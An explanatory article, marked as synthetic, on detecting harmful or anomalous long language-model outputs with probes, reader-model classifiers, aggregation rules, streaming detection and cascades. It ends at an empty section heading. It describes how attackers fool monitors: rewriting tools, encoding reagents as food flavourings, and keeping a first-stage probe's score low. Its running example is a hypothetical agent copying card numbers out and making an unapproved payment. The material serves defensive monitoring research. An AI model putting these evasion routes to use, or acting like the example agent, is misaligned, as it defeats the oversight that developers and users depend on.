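# Detecting harmful or anomalous properties of long model outputs with learned classifiers

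## What an output detector does, and three ways harm can lie in a long text

An output detector is a classifier that scores a text written by a language model and flags it when the score passes a threshold. AI developers train detectors to catch outputs that would do damage, such as instructions for making a weapon or commands that wreck a customer's computers, as well as outputs that look unlike the model's ordinary work. These outputs have become long. A chat reply may fill half a page, but an agent (a language model that works through a task on its own, running commands and reading the results) can leave a record the length of a novel. A single bad line is harder to find in a longer text, but a slant too faint to spot on one page may show clearly over four hundred.

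The first widely used detectors of this sort judged people's writing. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective in 2017 to score online comments for toxicity, and SalesTechStar later reported that it was processing 500 million requests a day. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used the tool to help evaluate their language models' output. Perspective will close at the end of 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an early attempt at very high reliability, using a classifier built to keep injuries out of machine-written fiction. Developers have since put classifiers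 on the outputs of deployed chat models, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system at Anthropic.

### From tokens to a flag

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move its billing system to a new payment provider. The agent works overnight, reading source files, running commands, writing a report comparing providers, and paying a few invoices. Its transcript is 200,000 tokens long. Tokens are the units of text a language model reads and writes, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. This transcript is the running example from here on.

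As the model processes each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest kind. It uses one layer from the middle of the model, where each token has a list of d numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the products to get that token's score. For the billing transcript this yields 200,000 scores, which an aggregation rule must combine into one. The simplest probe takes the mean. Another option is the maximum, in which case the result depends only on the highest-scoring token. The paper tests its probes only on prompts, the texts that users send in, but the arithmetic is the same for outputs.

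A probe adds little computation because it uses activations the monitored model has already computed. A reader model, a separate language model prompted or fine-tuned to judge the transcript as text, needs far more. Kramár and colleagues note that having a comparably capable model read every interaction could double the cost of the service. The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues is a fine-tuned reader model. At every token, it gives a new score estimating whether the whole output will turn out harmful, and the system stops the output as soon as a score exceeds the threshold.

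Developers can also combine the two in a cascade, where a detector that needs little compute screens everything and passes doubtful cases to one that needs more. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system lets the text through if the score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to the reader model if the score is in between.

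### Counting errors when harm is rare

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the detector's threshold raises both. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the detector flags.

The person reading the alerts cares most about what fraction of flags are correct, which none of these numbers measures. That fraction depends on how common the harm is. If a harm occurs in one output in 100,000, and a detector has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a million outputs divide up as follows.

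| Per million outputs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (10) | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless (999,990) | about 500 | about 999,490 |

The detector raises about 509 flags, of which 9, or under 2%, are correct. Perfect recall would add only one more correct flag. To make half the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.0009%, some 55 times lower. If the harm occurred in one output in a thousand, the same detector would be correct in nearly two flags out of three.

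The example also shows why the flag rate is useful. Developers don't know the true labels on live traffic, so they can't compute recall or the false-positive rate directly, but they can count flags. When harm is this rare, the flag rate (0.051% here) is nearly the same as the false-positive rate (0.05%). Sharma and colleagues report a figure of this kind for one of their systems, a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on live traffic. Recall can't be approximated this way, because a harmful output that the detector missed looks like all the others in the logs. Developers have to estimate recall on harmful texts that they have collected or made themselves.

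Whether a false-positive rate is tolerable depends on what happens when a text is flagged, and Redwood's injury classifier is the clearest case of a team accepting many false alarms to raise recall. In a deliberately small task, a language model received three sentences of fan fiction and wrote one more, and the classifier had to reject any sentence that described or implied a new injury or made an existing one worse. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a mid-sized language model on 166,210 snippets labelled by human contractors, about 10% of them injurious. They then looked for the lowest threshold at which human raters, comparing filtered with unfiltered sentences, found no noticeable loss of quality. That threshold was around 0.002, so the system rejected any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury.

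On 100,033 fresh snippets, 2,447 of them injurious, the baseline classifier missed two and had a false-positive rate of 25.5%. Filtering cut the rate of injurious sentences from about 2.4% to an estimated 0.003%, with an interval from zero to 0.007% because the estimate rests on only two misses. By the arithmetic above, roughly one flag in eleven was right. This was acceptable because the generator could replace any rejected sentence, but it would be unacceptable for the billing agent, where rejecting a transcript would discard a night's work. At one harmful output in 100,000, the same false-positive rate would produce about 255,000 false flags per million outputs.

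Those figures describe ordinary story sentences, but the team also tested the classifier against people trying to fool it. Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that it would miss, first by hand and then with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the score. In an informal trial, one contractor produced a successful example every 20 minutes with the tool, and only one in three and a half hours without it. Retraining on such examples helped somewhat. The contractors took about twice as long to fool the last classifier as the first, but they could still fool it. Redwood Research wrote in a retrospective that the original aim had been a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injurious completion.

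### Localized, cumulative and joint properties

A classifier that checks a one-sentence completion for an injury has little text to search. In a transcript of 200,000 tokens, how the harm is distributed matters a great deal.

A property is localized if one short passage, anywhere in the text, is enough to establish it. Suppose the billing agent runs a command during the night that copies the table of customers' card numbers to an outside server. Company policy always forbids this, so that one line is enough to classify the transcript as harmful, and the other 199,960 tokens are irrelevant. The difficulty is finding the line without flagging any of the thousands of harmless commands around it.

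A cumulative property shows only when many weak signs are added together. The agent's report comparing payment providers very slightly favours one of them in every paragraph, for example by using a warmer adjective or leaving a drawback for the end of a sentence. A fair-minded writer could have written any one of these paragraphs, but would be very unlikely to write four hundred that all lean the same way. The evidence for this kind of property therefore grows with the length of the text.

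A joint property depends on a combination of passages, none of which is enough to establish it alone. Suppose company policy requires a manager to approve any payment above $1,000 and to name the payee. Early in the transcript, a manager approves payments of up to $5,000 to supplier A. About 150,000 tokens later, the agent pays $4,800 to supplier B. The amount is within the approved limit, supplier B is a regular payee for small sums, and the approval is genuine. The breach is visible only when the amount, the payee and the approval are considered together. The payment would comply with the policy if it were $900, if it went to supplier A, or if the approval named supplier B. Scoring each passage for suspicion and adding up the scores would miss the breach, because no passage is suspicious by itself.

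Which category a harmful property falls into depends on the rule as much as on the text. If policy allowed agents to copy customer records to one approved backup server, and that server's name appeared only in a configuration file near the beginning of the transcript, the copying command alone would no longer show whether the agent had broken the rule. The property would then be joint instead of localized. Much of what developers call harmful is probably a mix of the two.

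*AgentHazard* (2026) provides evidence that joint harm causes trouble in practice. It is a benchmark for agents that operate computers, in which each harmful task is split into steps that look innocent. *AgentHazard* tested guard models, which are reader models fine-tuned to flag unsafe text, on the task descriptions but not on the agents' outputs. Given only the first step, no guard model flagged more than 5% of the tasks. Given all the steps together, the best guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, flagged 27%, and three sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged between 15% and 17%. The largest Qwen3Guard did no better than the smallest, which *AgentHazard* takes as a sign that the bottleneck is training data rather than model size.

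The rise from 4% to 27% is consistent with a joint property but does not prove one. The published results cover the first step, the first two, and so on, but no later step read alone. Some of the increase may therefore come from tasks in which step three or four would have set off the guard model by itself.

Some detectors look explicitly for the individual elements of a combination. The classifier in *GAVEL* (2026) reads the activations at each token and estimates whether each element on a list is present. Posing as a human is one element, and using payment tools is another. In 54% of the malicious dialogues it detected, some tokens carried several elements at once. The billing agent's payment is harder to detect this way because the approval and the transfer are 150,000 tokens apart. A detector looking at the transfer can connect the two only if it has kept some record of the approval,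 or if the agent's own activations at the transfer still contain information about it.

### Harmful outputs and anomalous ones

So far the developer has known what to look for. For training, "harmful" means that labelled examples of the harm exist, such as real or invented transcripts containing stolen card numbers. "Anomalous" means that only ordinary behaviour is known. The company may have five thousand transcripts from earlier nights, with nothing wrong in them as far as anyone can tell, and no example of what might go wrong next.

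*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* defines the second task as sorting a neural network's untrusted inputs into normal and anomalous, given a set of trusted inputs on which the network's behaviour is assumed to be normal. The person training the detector may have some of the untrusted inputs, but without labels, which would make the task ordinary supervised learning. According to the same document, the field has no generally accepted formal definition of an anomaly. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) takes a statistical approach, starting from the hypothesis that anomalous examples make the network behave in ways that are outliers compared with its normal behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a more ambitious approach, which is to find the reason why a regularity normally holds and then check whether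 that reason still applies on each new input. In its example, a camera shows a diamond in a vault. The picture normally looks right because the diamond is there, but after someone has tampered with the sensors it looks right for a different reason, and the detector should catch that change.

Neither label, harmful or anomalous, implies the other. If the billing agent works in Portuguese for the first time, its transcript is anomalous but quite possibly harmless. If all five thousand earlier reports favoured the same payment provider, the slant is part of ordinary behaviour even if it is harmful, and a detector trained only on ordinary behaviour can't be expected to flag it.

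### How many labelled examples a learner needs

When examples of the harm do exist, the number of labelled examples needed to learn a classifier to a stated accuracy is called the sample complexity. Steve Hanneke's *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) uses the standard definition, in which PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The sample complexity is the smallest number of examples from which some learning method will, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a classifier with an error rate of at most ε. Here ε is the error that the developer will tolerate, and δ allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

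Sample complexity depends on how rich a family of classifiers the learner chooses from. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Half-spaces are the standard example and the relevant one here. A half-space classifier multiplies each of d numbers by a weight, adds the results, and flags the example if the sum exceeds a cut-off. With two numbers per example, the examples are points on a plane and the classifier is a straight line with "flag" on one side. Three points at the corners of a triangle can be marked "flag" or "pass" in eight ways, and some line produces each of them. No arrangement of four points allows every labelling. At the corners of a square, for instance, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension is therefore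 three. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) shows that for d numbers it is d + 1.

A learner can fail when it has too few examples for its family of classifiers. If the family can label 2m points in every possible way, a learner that sees the labels of m of them can infer nothing about the other m, because whatever the other labels are, some classifier in the family fits all 2m. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that for any learning method, there is a data source for which the family contains a perfect classifier, but after m examples the method has at least a 1/7 probability of returning a classifier that errs at least 1/8 of the time.

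The positive results also depend on the VC dimension, v. If the family contains a perfect classifier, the number of examples needed grows as (v + log(1/δ))/ε. The textbook upper bound has an extra factor of log(1/ε), which Hanneke's paper removed. If the family contains no perfect classifier and the learner can only come within ε of the best one, the number grows as (v + log(1/δ))/ε². A linear probe that reads 4,000 activations is a half-space with VC dimension 4,001, so at ε = 1% the first formula gives about 400,000 examples and the second about 40 million. Both formulas leave out constant factors and give guarantees for the least favourable source of data, so they are poor predictors of how many examples a particular probe will need.

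A transcript usually determines its own label, because it shows whether the card numbers were sent. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, in which a fixed rule determines every label but may lie outside the family of classifiers. The number of examples needed then grows as 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/ε², provided that any two classifiers in the family disagree on a limited number of points. For families without such a limit, including half-spaces, an earlier result of Ben-David and Urner shows that the growth remains 1/ε².

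Longer texts do not by themselves require more examples, because length affects these formulas only through the family of classifiers. A probe that averages the activations over the whole transcript before weighting them has 4,000 weights, however long the text is. A classifier with a separate weight for every activation at each of 200,000 positions would have 800 million weights and a similarly large VC dimension.

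All of this assumes, as Ben-David and colleagues state, that training and future examples come independently from the same unknown source. This assumption causes problems when harm is rare. If one output in 100,000 is harmful, a detector that never flags anything has an error rate of 0.001%, so a guarantee of 1% error is worthless. A training set drawn from real traffic would also contain almost no harm to learn from, so developers raise the proportion of harmful examples. In Redwood's training set, 10% of the snippets were injurious, compared with 2.4% in the test set.

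A change only in the proportion of harmful texts does little damage, because recall is measured only on harmful texts and the false-positive rate only on harmless ones. A change in the texts themselves is more serious. This is what "distribution shift" usually means, a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. Redwood's contractors produced such a shift deliberately, sentence by sentence, but length can also cause one unintentionally. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalize to long ones, and that training on long prompts to similar effect cost more than ten times as much.

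## How classifiers are trained to score long outputs

The company running the billing agent wants to catch thefts of card numbers but has no transcript of such a theft. Because harm is rare in real traffic, developers have language models write most of the training examples. They then have to label the examples, choose a scoring model, and decide how to combine its scores into a flag. Long outputs complicate each of these steps.

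### From written rules to training examples

Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which kinds of content the classifier should block or allow. Their constitution for chemical weapons, for instance, prohibits help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model that was not trained to refuse harmful requests writes queries covering these categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model discards any refusals, because a refusal labeled "harmful" would train the classifier on a wrong label.

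The researchers then vary the examples without changing their meaning. They translate and paraphrase them, change the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), and wrap requests in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They also give a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and ask it for new ones. Some of these are long attacks spread over several turns. To produce them, the model writes a template and fills it in with further calls. Finally, they add a pool of harmless text from contractors.

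"Harmless" here means only that the content falls outside what the classifier is meant to detect. The permitted list for the chemical-weapons classifier includes gardening advice and the chemistry of baking, but also making a fake ID and planning an assassination. Sharma and colleagues call the permitted categories essential for limiting false alarms. They also warn that poor attack examples can make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each invented jailbreak gets a harmful answer from an unprotected model.

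The billing company could write one rule against copying customer records to outside servers and another permitting backups to the company's own. The two sets of transcripts would share nearly all their vocabulary, so the classifier would have to learn to look at the destination. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an openly released classifier for prompts, applies this idea throughout its constitution of 2,940 subcategories. Every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and wording but a different intent. The report also points out a weakness of the whole approach. Model-written prompts tend to be clean and uniform in style, so a classifier can look more accurate on synthetic tests than it will be on real traffic.

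Synthetic data can also differ in length from the text a detector scores in use. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Sharma and colleagues found that inputs averaged about 19,000 tokens and outputs about 600. Developers building a classifier for that traffic have little reason to train it on outputs like the billing transcript, which is more than 300 times longer than the average output.

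### One label for the whole output, or one for each token

Developers can label a synthetic output as a whole with almost no work, because they know what kind of text they asked the model to write. For a stolen-card transcript, though, this label shows only that something is wrong somewhere in 200,000 tokens. Labeling every token would identify the 40 or so that make up the copying command.

Li, Sheng and colleagues, in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), built a dataset of this second kind. FineHarm contains about 29,000 prompts with responses, with a label for every response token. To produce the labels, the researchers first compared how likely each token was under an uncensored model and a safety-trained version of it, and then tried asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words. They checked the results by hand and found that neither method produced reasonable labels.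 Instead, they had a language model label each sentence, and then marked every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful.

As part of this procedure, the team kept a harmful response only if at least one of its sentences was harmful by itself, and a harmless response only if none was. The finished dataset has 12,837 of the 14,064 harmful responses they collected, but only 16,245 of the 29,564 harmless ones. This filter therefore removed joint harm, which appears only when several sentences are combined. It probably also removed many harmless texts that look harmful in places, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

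Much of the remaining text is harmful. Harmful responses to harmful prompts average about 400 words, and 46% of their sentences and 33% of their words are labeled harmful, spread fairly evenly from beginning to end. In the billing transcript, 0.02% of tokens would be labeled harmful.

Li and colleagues used FineHarm to train their Streaming Content Monitor, a fine-tuned reader model that scores each token as it appears. During training it also has a second scorer, which judges the whole response from the last token. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has three parts:

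L = α·L_token + (1 − α)·L_whole + β·L_logic

The first two terms of the loss penalize wrong labels for tokens and for whole responses, and α sets the balance between them. The third term, L_logic = −log(1 − c_whole + c_whole·c_token), penalizes contradictions between the token scores and the whole-response score. Here c_whole is the second scorer's probability that the response is harmful, and c_token is the highest token score. L_logic is large only when c_whole is high and c_token is low. In use, the team drops the second scorer, and the monitor flags a response once k tokens have passed the threshold.

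The researchers compared the monitor with an ordinary classifier of the same size, trained on whole responses. They tested the ordinary classifier on complete responses and, separately, on each successive prefix (the text written so far). The results are for models with 1.5 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers).

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, complete responses | 98.3% | 1.9% |
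| Ordinary classifier, every prefix | 98.7% | 20.8% |
| Streaming Content Monitor | 98.0% | 2.1% |

The ordinary classifier raised about eleven times as many false alarms when used on prefixes. Li and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between training on complete texts and judging incomplete ones. Repeated testing must also contribute, since each prefix is another opportunity for a false alarm. The monitor avoided most of this increase, and it stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average. The data partly explain that speed, because a text in which a third of the words are harmful can be detected early.

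The counting rule, which flags a text once at least k tokens are marked, would also need changing for long outputs because it counts marks over the whole text. The researchers capped inputs at 4,096 tokens and found that raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of flags that were correct from about 84% to 98% but lowered recall from about 99% to 91%. If a monitor wrongly marked one harmless token in 10,000, a harmless transcript of 200,000 tokens would have about 20 marks, well above any k they tested.

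*NExT-Guard* (2026) argues that labels for single tokens are prohibitively expensive and inherently subjective, because whether a token is harmful often depends on distant context. It instead takes an existing classifier trained on whole responses, finds internal features that separate safe from unsafe samples, and tracks those features token by token. *SentGuard* (2026) labels sentences rather than tokens or whole responses, and its detector checks each completed sentence before releasing it to the user.

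### Reader models, probes and partly retrained copies

Sharma and colleagues fine-tune a reader model that scores each token with a "value head", a small added layer that turns the model's internal state into one number. They prefer fine-tuning to prompting a general-purpose model because training lets them fix particular weaknesses, and because a specialized model can be smaller.

A reader model that sees only the output can miss harm that is apparent only when the output is read with the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same Anthropic researchers, describes how attackers got a model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings. The output looked innocent by itself, but anyone who had read the prompt could decode it. The team responded with an "exchange classifier", a reader model that sees the prompt together with the output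 so far.

A reader model repeats work that the monitored model has already done on the same text. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of reusing that work, the probe and a partly retrained copy of the monitored model. The copy shares all of the monitored model's computation except the last layer or last few layers. The original layers, unchanged, continue producing the output, while a retrained duplicate of them classifies the text as harmful or not.

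The team trained all of these on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were attempts to get information about biological weapons. The team then compared them with standalone classifiers of several sizes, using recall averaged over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. For commercial reasons, the costs given for the probes and the retrained layer are rough illustrations.

| Detector | Added cost, as a share of the monitored model's | Performance |
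|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean over tokens | 0.1% | Below a standalone classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe, moving average over tokens | 0.1% | Between standalone classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on an added question | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| Copy with one layer retrained | 4.25% | Similar to a standalone classifier costing 25% |

The "added question" is a passage appended to the text to ask the monitored model whether the text contains harmful biological information. The probe reads the activations at the question's last token, by which point the model could have gathered the relevant information. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement.

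These results are limited evidence about long outputs under attack, because the detectors read only prompts and none of the attacks in the test set targeted them. The team made about 4,000 of these attacks by altering a fixed set of dangerous biological questions, and about 2,500 came from people trying to beat different classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that probes might do relatively worse against direct attacks.

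### Aggregation rules

The first two rows of that table describe the same probe with the same training and differ only in the aggregation rule. Changing that rule took the probe from performing worse than the smallest standalone classifier to performing better than one that cost 20 times as much to run.

Suppose a probe gives ten consecutive tokens the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The third token is a false alarm, perhaps the word "kill" in a comment about stopping a program. Tokens seven to nine are part of the command that copies the card numbers. A good rule should score this sequence clearly higher than the same sequence with tokens seven to nine replaced by ordinary words that score 0.1. In the formulas, sₜ is the score of token t and T is the number of tokens.

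| Rule | Formula | With the command | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + s_T) / T | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Exponential moving average | largest eₜ, where eₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·eₜ₋₁ and e₀ = 0 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Attention-weighted mean | (a₁s₁ + … + a_T·s_T) / (a₁ + … + a_T) | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Maximum | largest sₜ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Maximum of rolling means | largest mean of w consecutive scores | 0.73 | 0.37 |

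The maximum gives both sequences the same score because the false alarm is the highest value in each. The mean distinguishes them but depends on length. Adding ninety harmless tokens at 0.1 would lower the first sequence's score from 0.37 to 0.13.

The exponential moving average is a running score that gives recent tokens more influence. With α = 0.5, the value Cunningham and colleagues chose after preliminary tests, a token's influence halves with each token that follows. The false alarm raises the running score to 0.49, and the score then decays. The command raises it to 0.66 because the effects of its three tokens accumulate.

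In the attention-weighted mean, the probe learns a second list of numbers, q, and sets each weight to aₜ = exp(q·xₜ), where xₜ is the list of activations at token t and q·xₜ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. The example assumes the probe has learned to give each token of a copying command five times the weight of other tokens. The score is then (5 × 2.2 + 1.5) / 22, or 0.57.

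The maximum of rolling means averages the scores in each stretch of w consecutive tokens (three here) and keeps the highest average. According to *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), nobody appears to have used it on activations before. Another option considered in that paper is to use only the last token's score, which is 0.1 here and would miss the theft.

Kramár and colleagues built further rules from these. Their attention probes pass the activations through a small neural network, then apply several "heads", each with its own learned weights, and add up the results. A variant called MultiMax replaces each head's weighted mean with a maximum. Another variant takes attention-weighted means within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

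All of these rules can run while the model is still generating its output. Even the attention-weighted mean needs only two running totals per head, one for the numerator and one for the denominator.

### Judging an output before it is finished

Most chat services show text to the user as the model writes it, so a detector that runs only on the finished output is too late. An agent's commands also take effect as soon as they run. So the detector has to score prefixes, but its training labels are for whole outputs.

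Two billing transcripts might be identical for the first 150,000 tokens, after which the model copies the card numbers to an outside server in one and finishes the job properly in the other. The first is labeled "harmful" and the second "harmless". If training penalizes wrong predictions equally at every token, it pushes the score for the shared part towards 1 in the first transcript and towards 0 in the second. The classifier minimizes the total penalty on the shared part by scoring it 0.5 throughout, even though nothing in it is harmful.

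According to *FreoStream* (2026), judging part of a text without the rest leads detectors to block sensitive but harmless content and to miss harmful content produced by jailbreaks. Several methods have been proposed for training detectors to judge partial text, and they differ on what score a harmless prefix should get.

One answer is to treat the score as a forecast. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) has a model write several possible continuations of each prefix, has a judge score them, and uses the resulting estimate of future risk as the training target. On this view, the correct score for the shared part is 0.5 if half of its continuations end in theft. Such a detector can stop an output before any harm appears, but it will also stop some that would have turned out fine. Labeling long transcripts would also take a lot of computation, since each label requires writing several possible endings.

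The other approach is to score a harmless prefix as harmless. *Kelp* (2025) does this by assuming that responses start out harmless. It trains the scores of the first few tokens towards "harmless" and those of the last few towards the label for the whole response, and it penalizes any drop in the harm score as the response proceeds. This suits responses that start harmless and become harmful.

Sharma and colleagues began by comparing the score at each token with the label, as in the example above, and over the first three quarters of training moved gradually to comparing the highest score so far. The highest score determines the outcome in use, because the system can't take back a decision to stop. But training on it from the start can be unstable, because the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token.

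*Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces this with a method for probes that has two parts. The first smooths the scores. At each token the probe produces a logit, zₜ, which is its score before conversion to a probability. A logit of 0 means 50%, +4 means about 98%, and −4 means about 2%. Training uses the mean of the last 16 logits:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

A single token with a freakishly high logit then has little effect, and only a run of suspicious tokens can raise the score much.

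The second part is a weighted loss:

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(z̄ᵤ/τ)

Here y is the label for the whole exchange, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and σ converts a logit to a probability. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the penalty at one token, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. At a logit of 4, it is about 0.02 if the exchange is labeled harmful and about 4 if it is labeled harmless. The weights wₜ are computed with a softmax, so they add up to 1, and they are largest where the probe gives the highest probability of harm. The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are. A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring stretch, and a very large one weights all tokens almost equally. The team used τ = 1.

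The two made-up exchanges below show the effect. In the first, the probe correctly scores 1,000 harmless tokens at −4 and then the 50 tokens that contain the harm at +4. The second exchange is harmless, but the probe wrongly scores ten of its tokens at +4.

| Exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful; 1,000 tokens at −4, 50 at +4 | 3.83 | 0.04 |
| Harmless; 1,000 tokens at −4, 10 at +4 | 0.06 | 3.89 |

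With equal weights, training penalizes the probe for correctly scoring the beginning of a harmful output as harmless, but barely penalizes a false alarm in a harmless one. Softmax weights reduce the first penalty and increase the second. The increase matters as much as the reduction, because one false alarm is enough to cut off a legitimate answer.

The protection weakens as texts get longer. If the harmless beginning were 199,950 tokens long instead of 1,000, with the same logits, its tokens would hold 57% of the weight and the loss would rise to 2.3. The probe could lower the loss again by scoring those tokens at −8, so the method can still work on long texts, but the probe has to be more confident. The published tests cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so they don't show whether probes can do this at the length of the billing transcript.

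Those tests used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's models, and about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by people whose attacks were not used in training. The team set every detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and measured how many attacks succeeded. The probe trained without smoothing or softmax weights did worst. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best. Using both also beat the highest-score-so-far training that Sharma and colleagues had used and their gradual version of it. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results.

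A probe that read the activations of every layer let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers consistently let through more. The all-layer probe did better than the smaller of two fine-tuned reader models and nearly as well as the larger. However, it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions, which is a drawback for a detector meant to distinguish ordinary chemistry questions from ones about chemical weapons.

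In deployment, the team replaced the 16-token mean with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number for each conversation in progress instead of the last 16 scores.

### Stopping in time

In these tests, an attack counted as blocked if the detector flagged it at any point, even at the last token. The team notes that this may understate how many attacks succeed, since a user might have read the dangerous part before the flag.

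Sharma and colleagues checked for this problem in 2025. Their system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts. The input classifier stopped some attempts before any output appeared. For the others, the researchers cut the output at the token where the output classifier's score first passed the threshold, then used a language model to classify whether the text before the cut was harmful. It classified 117 of these truncated outputs as harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

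That percentage describes the whole system. Calculating how often the output classifier stops too late would require dividing 117 by the number of outputs it cut short, which the paper doesn't report. The classifier would have been late 2.3% of the time if it had cut short 5,000 outputs, or 11.7% of the time if it had cut short 1,000.

Stopping a harmful output also depends on the software around the classifier. During the same project, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an output, which made it seem that one participant in a test of the defences had found a jailbreak that worked on everything. The billing agent could write and run the copying command three times within 128 tokens, so a detector for agents has to finish its check before each command runs.

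### Cascades and ensembles

The first reason to combine detectors is that a probe needs far less computation than a reader model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives an example using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which it describes as having 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe on every layer does one multiplication and one addition for each activation, so it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377 thousand. A small reader model with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is about 21,000 times as many. Over the whole billing transcript, the probe would need about 75 billion operations and the reader model about 1.6 quadrillion. The reader model's figure is too low because it leaves out the part of the computation per token that grows with the length of the text.

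Cunningham and colleagues give the average compute used by a two-stage cascade as C₁ + f·C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are the compute used by each stage and f is the share of harmless texts that reach the second. An earlier Anthropic cascade used a small reader model as its first stage. This model used a third as much compute as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The later design replaced the small model, which accounted for most of that compute, with a probe that uses almost none and passed on about 5.5% of traffic. This reduced the total to roughly 5.5%, about an eighth of the earlier figure.

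Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade often did slightly better than its second stage alone, even though the reader model never receives the texts that the probe clears. They attribute this to the two detectors making different mistakes. Suppose the probe passes 99% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones to the reader model, which by itself has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If their errors are unrelated, the cascade has 94% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.005%. The developer can then lower the reader model's threshold to catch more harmful texts, until the false-positive rate is back at 0.1%. If the probe instead passed on every harmless text that the reader model wrongly flags, the cascade would have the same false-positive rate as the reader model alone, and the developer would have no room to lower the threshold.

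An ensemble averages the two detectors' logits, which helps more when their errors are less correlated. If both detectors' errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, averaging multiplies that variance by (1 + ρ)/2. This halves the variance if the errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 5% if their correlation is 0.9.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* offers evidence that a probe and a reader model complement each other in this way. Averaging the probe's scores with those of the larger reader model stopped considerably more attacks than either did alone, while averaging two reader models brought only a modest gain. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the reader model's than the two reader models' scores were with each other. The correlations are only indirect evidence, since two detectors' scores can also agree because both are right. The researchers chose the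 weights for each average on the same attacks they used for testing, which slightly inflates the results, though equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and reader model.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a reader model has access only to the text, while a probe has access to the monitored model's internal activations as it generated that text.

Anthropic's final design is both a cascade and an ensemble. The probe scores every exchange, and when its score passes a threshold, the reader model scores the exchange too. The decision is then based on a weighted average of their logits, with 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the reader model. Kramár and colleagues instead use a two-threshold cascade, in which the reader model alone classifies the doubtful cases. On prompts, pairing their probe with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error than Flash alone at about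 a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

In both designs, an attacker who can keep the probe's score low never triggers the reader model, and tests on a fixed set of attacks can't measure this weakness. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a slightly weaker first stage could give such an attacker a significant advantage if it turns out to be the easier stage to fool.

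## Theory: one harmful passage against many weak signs

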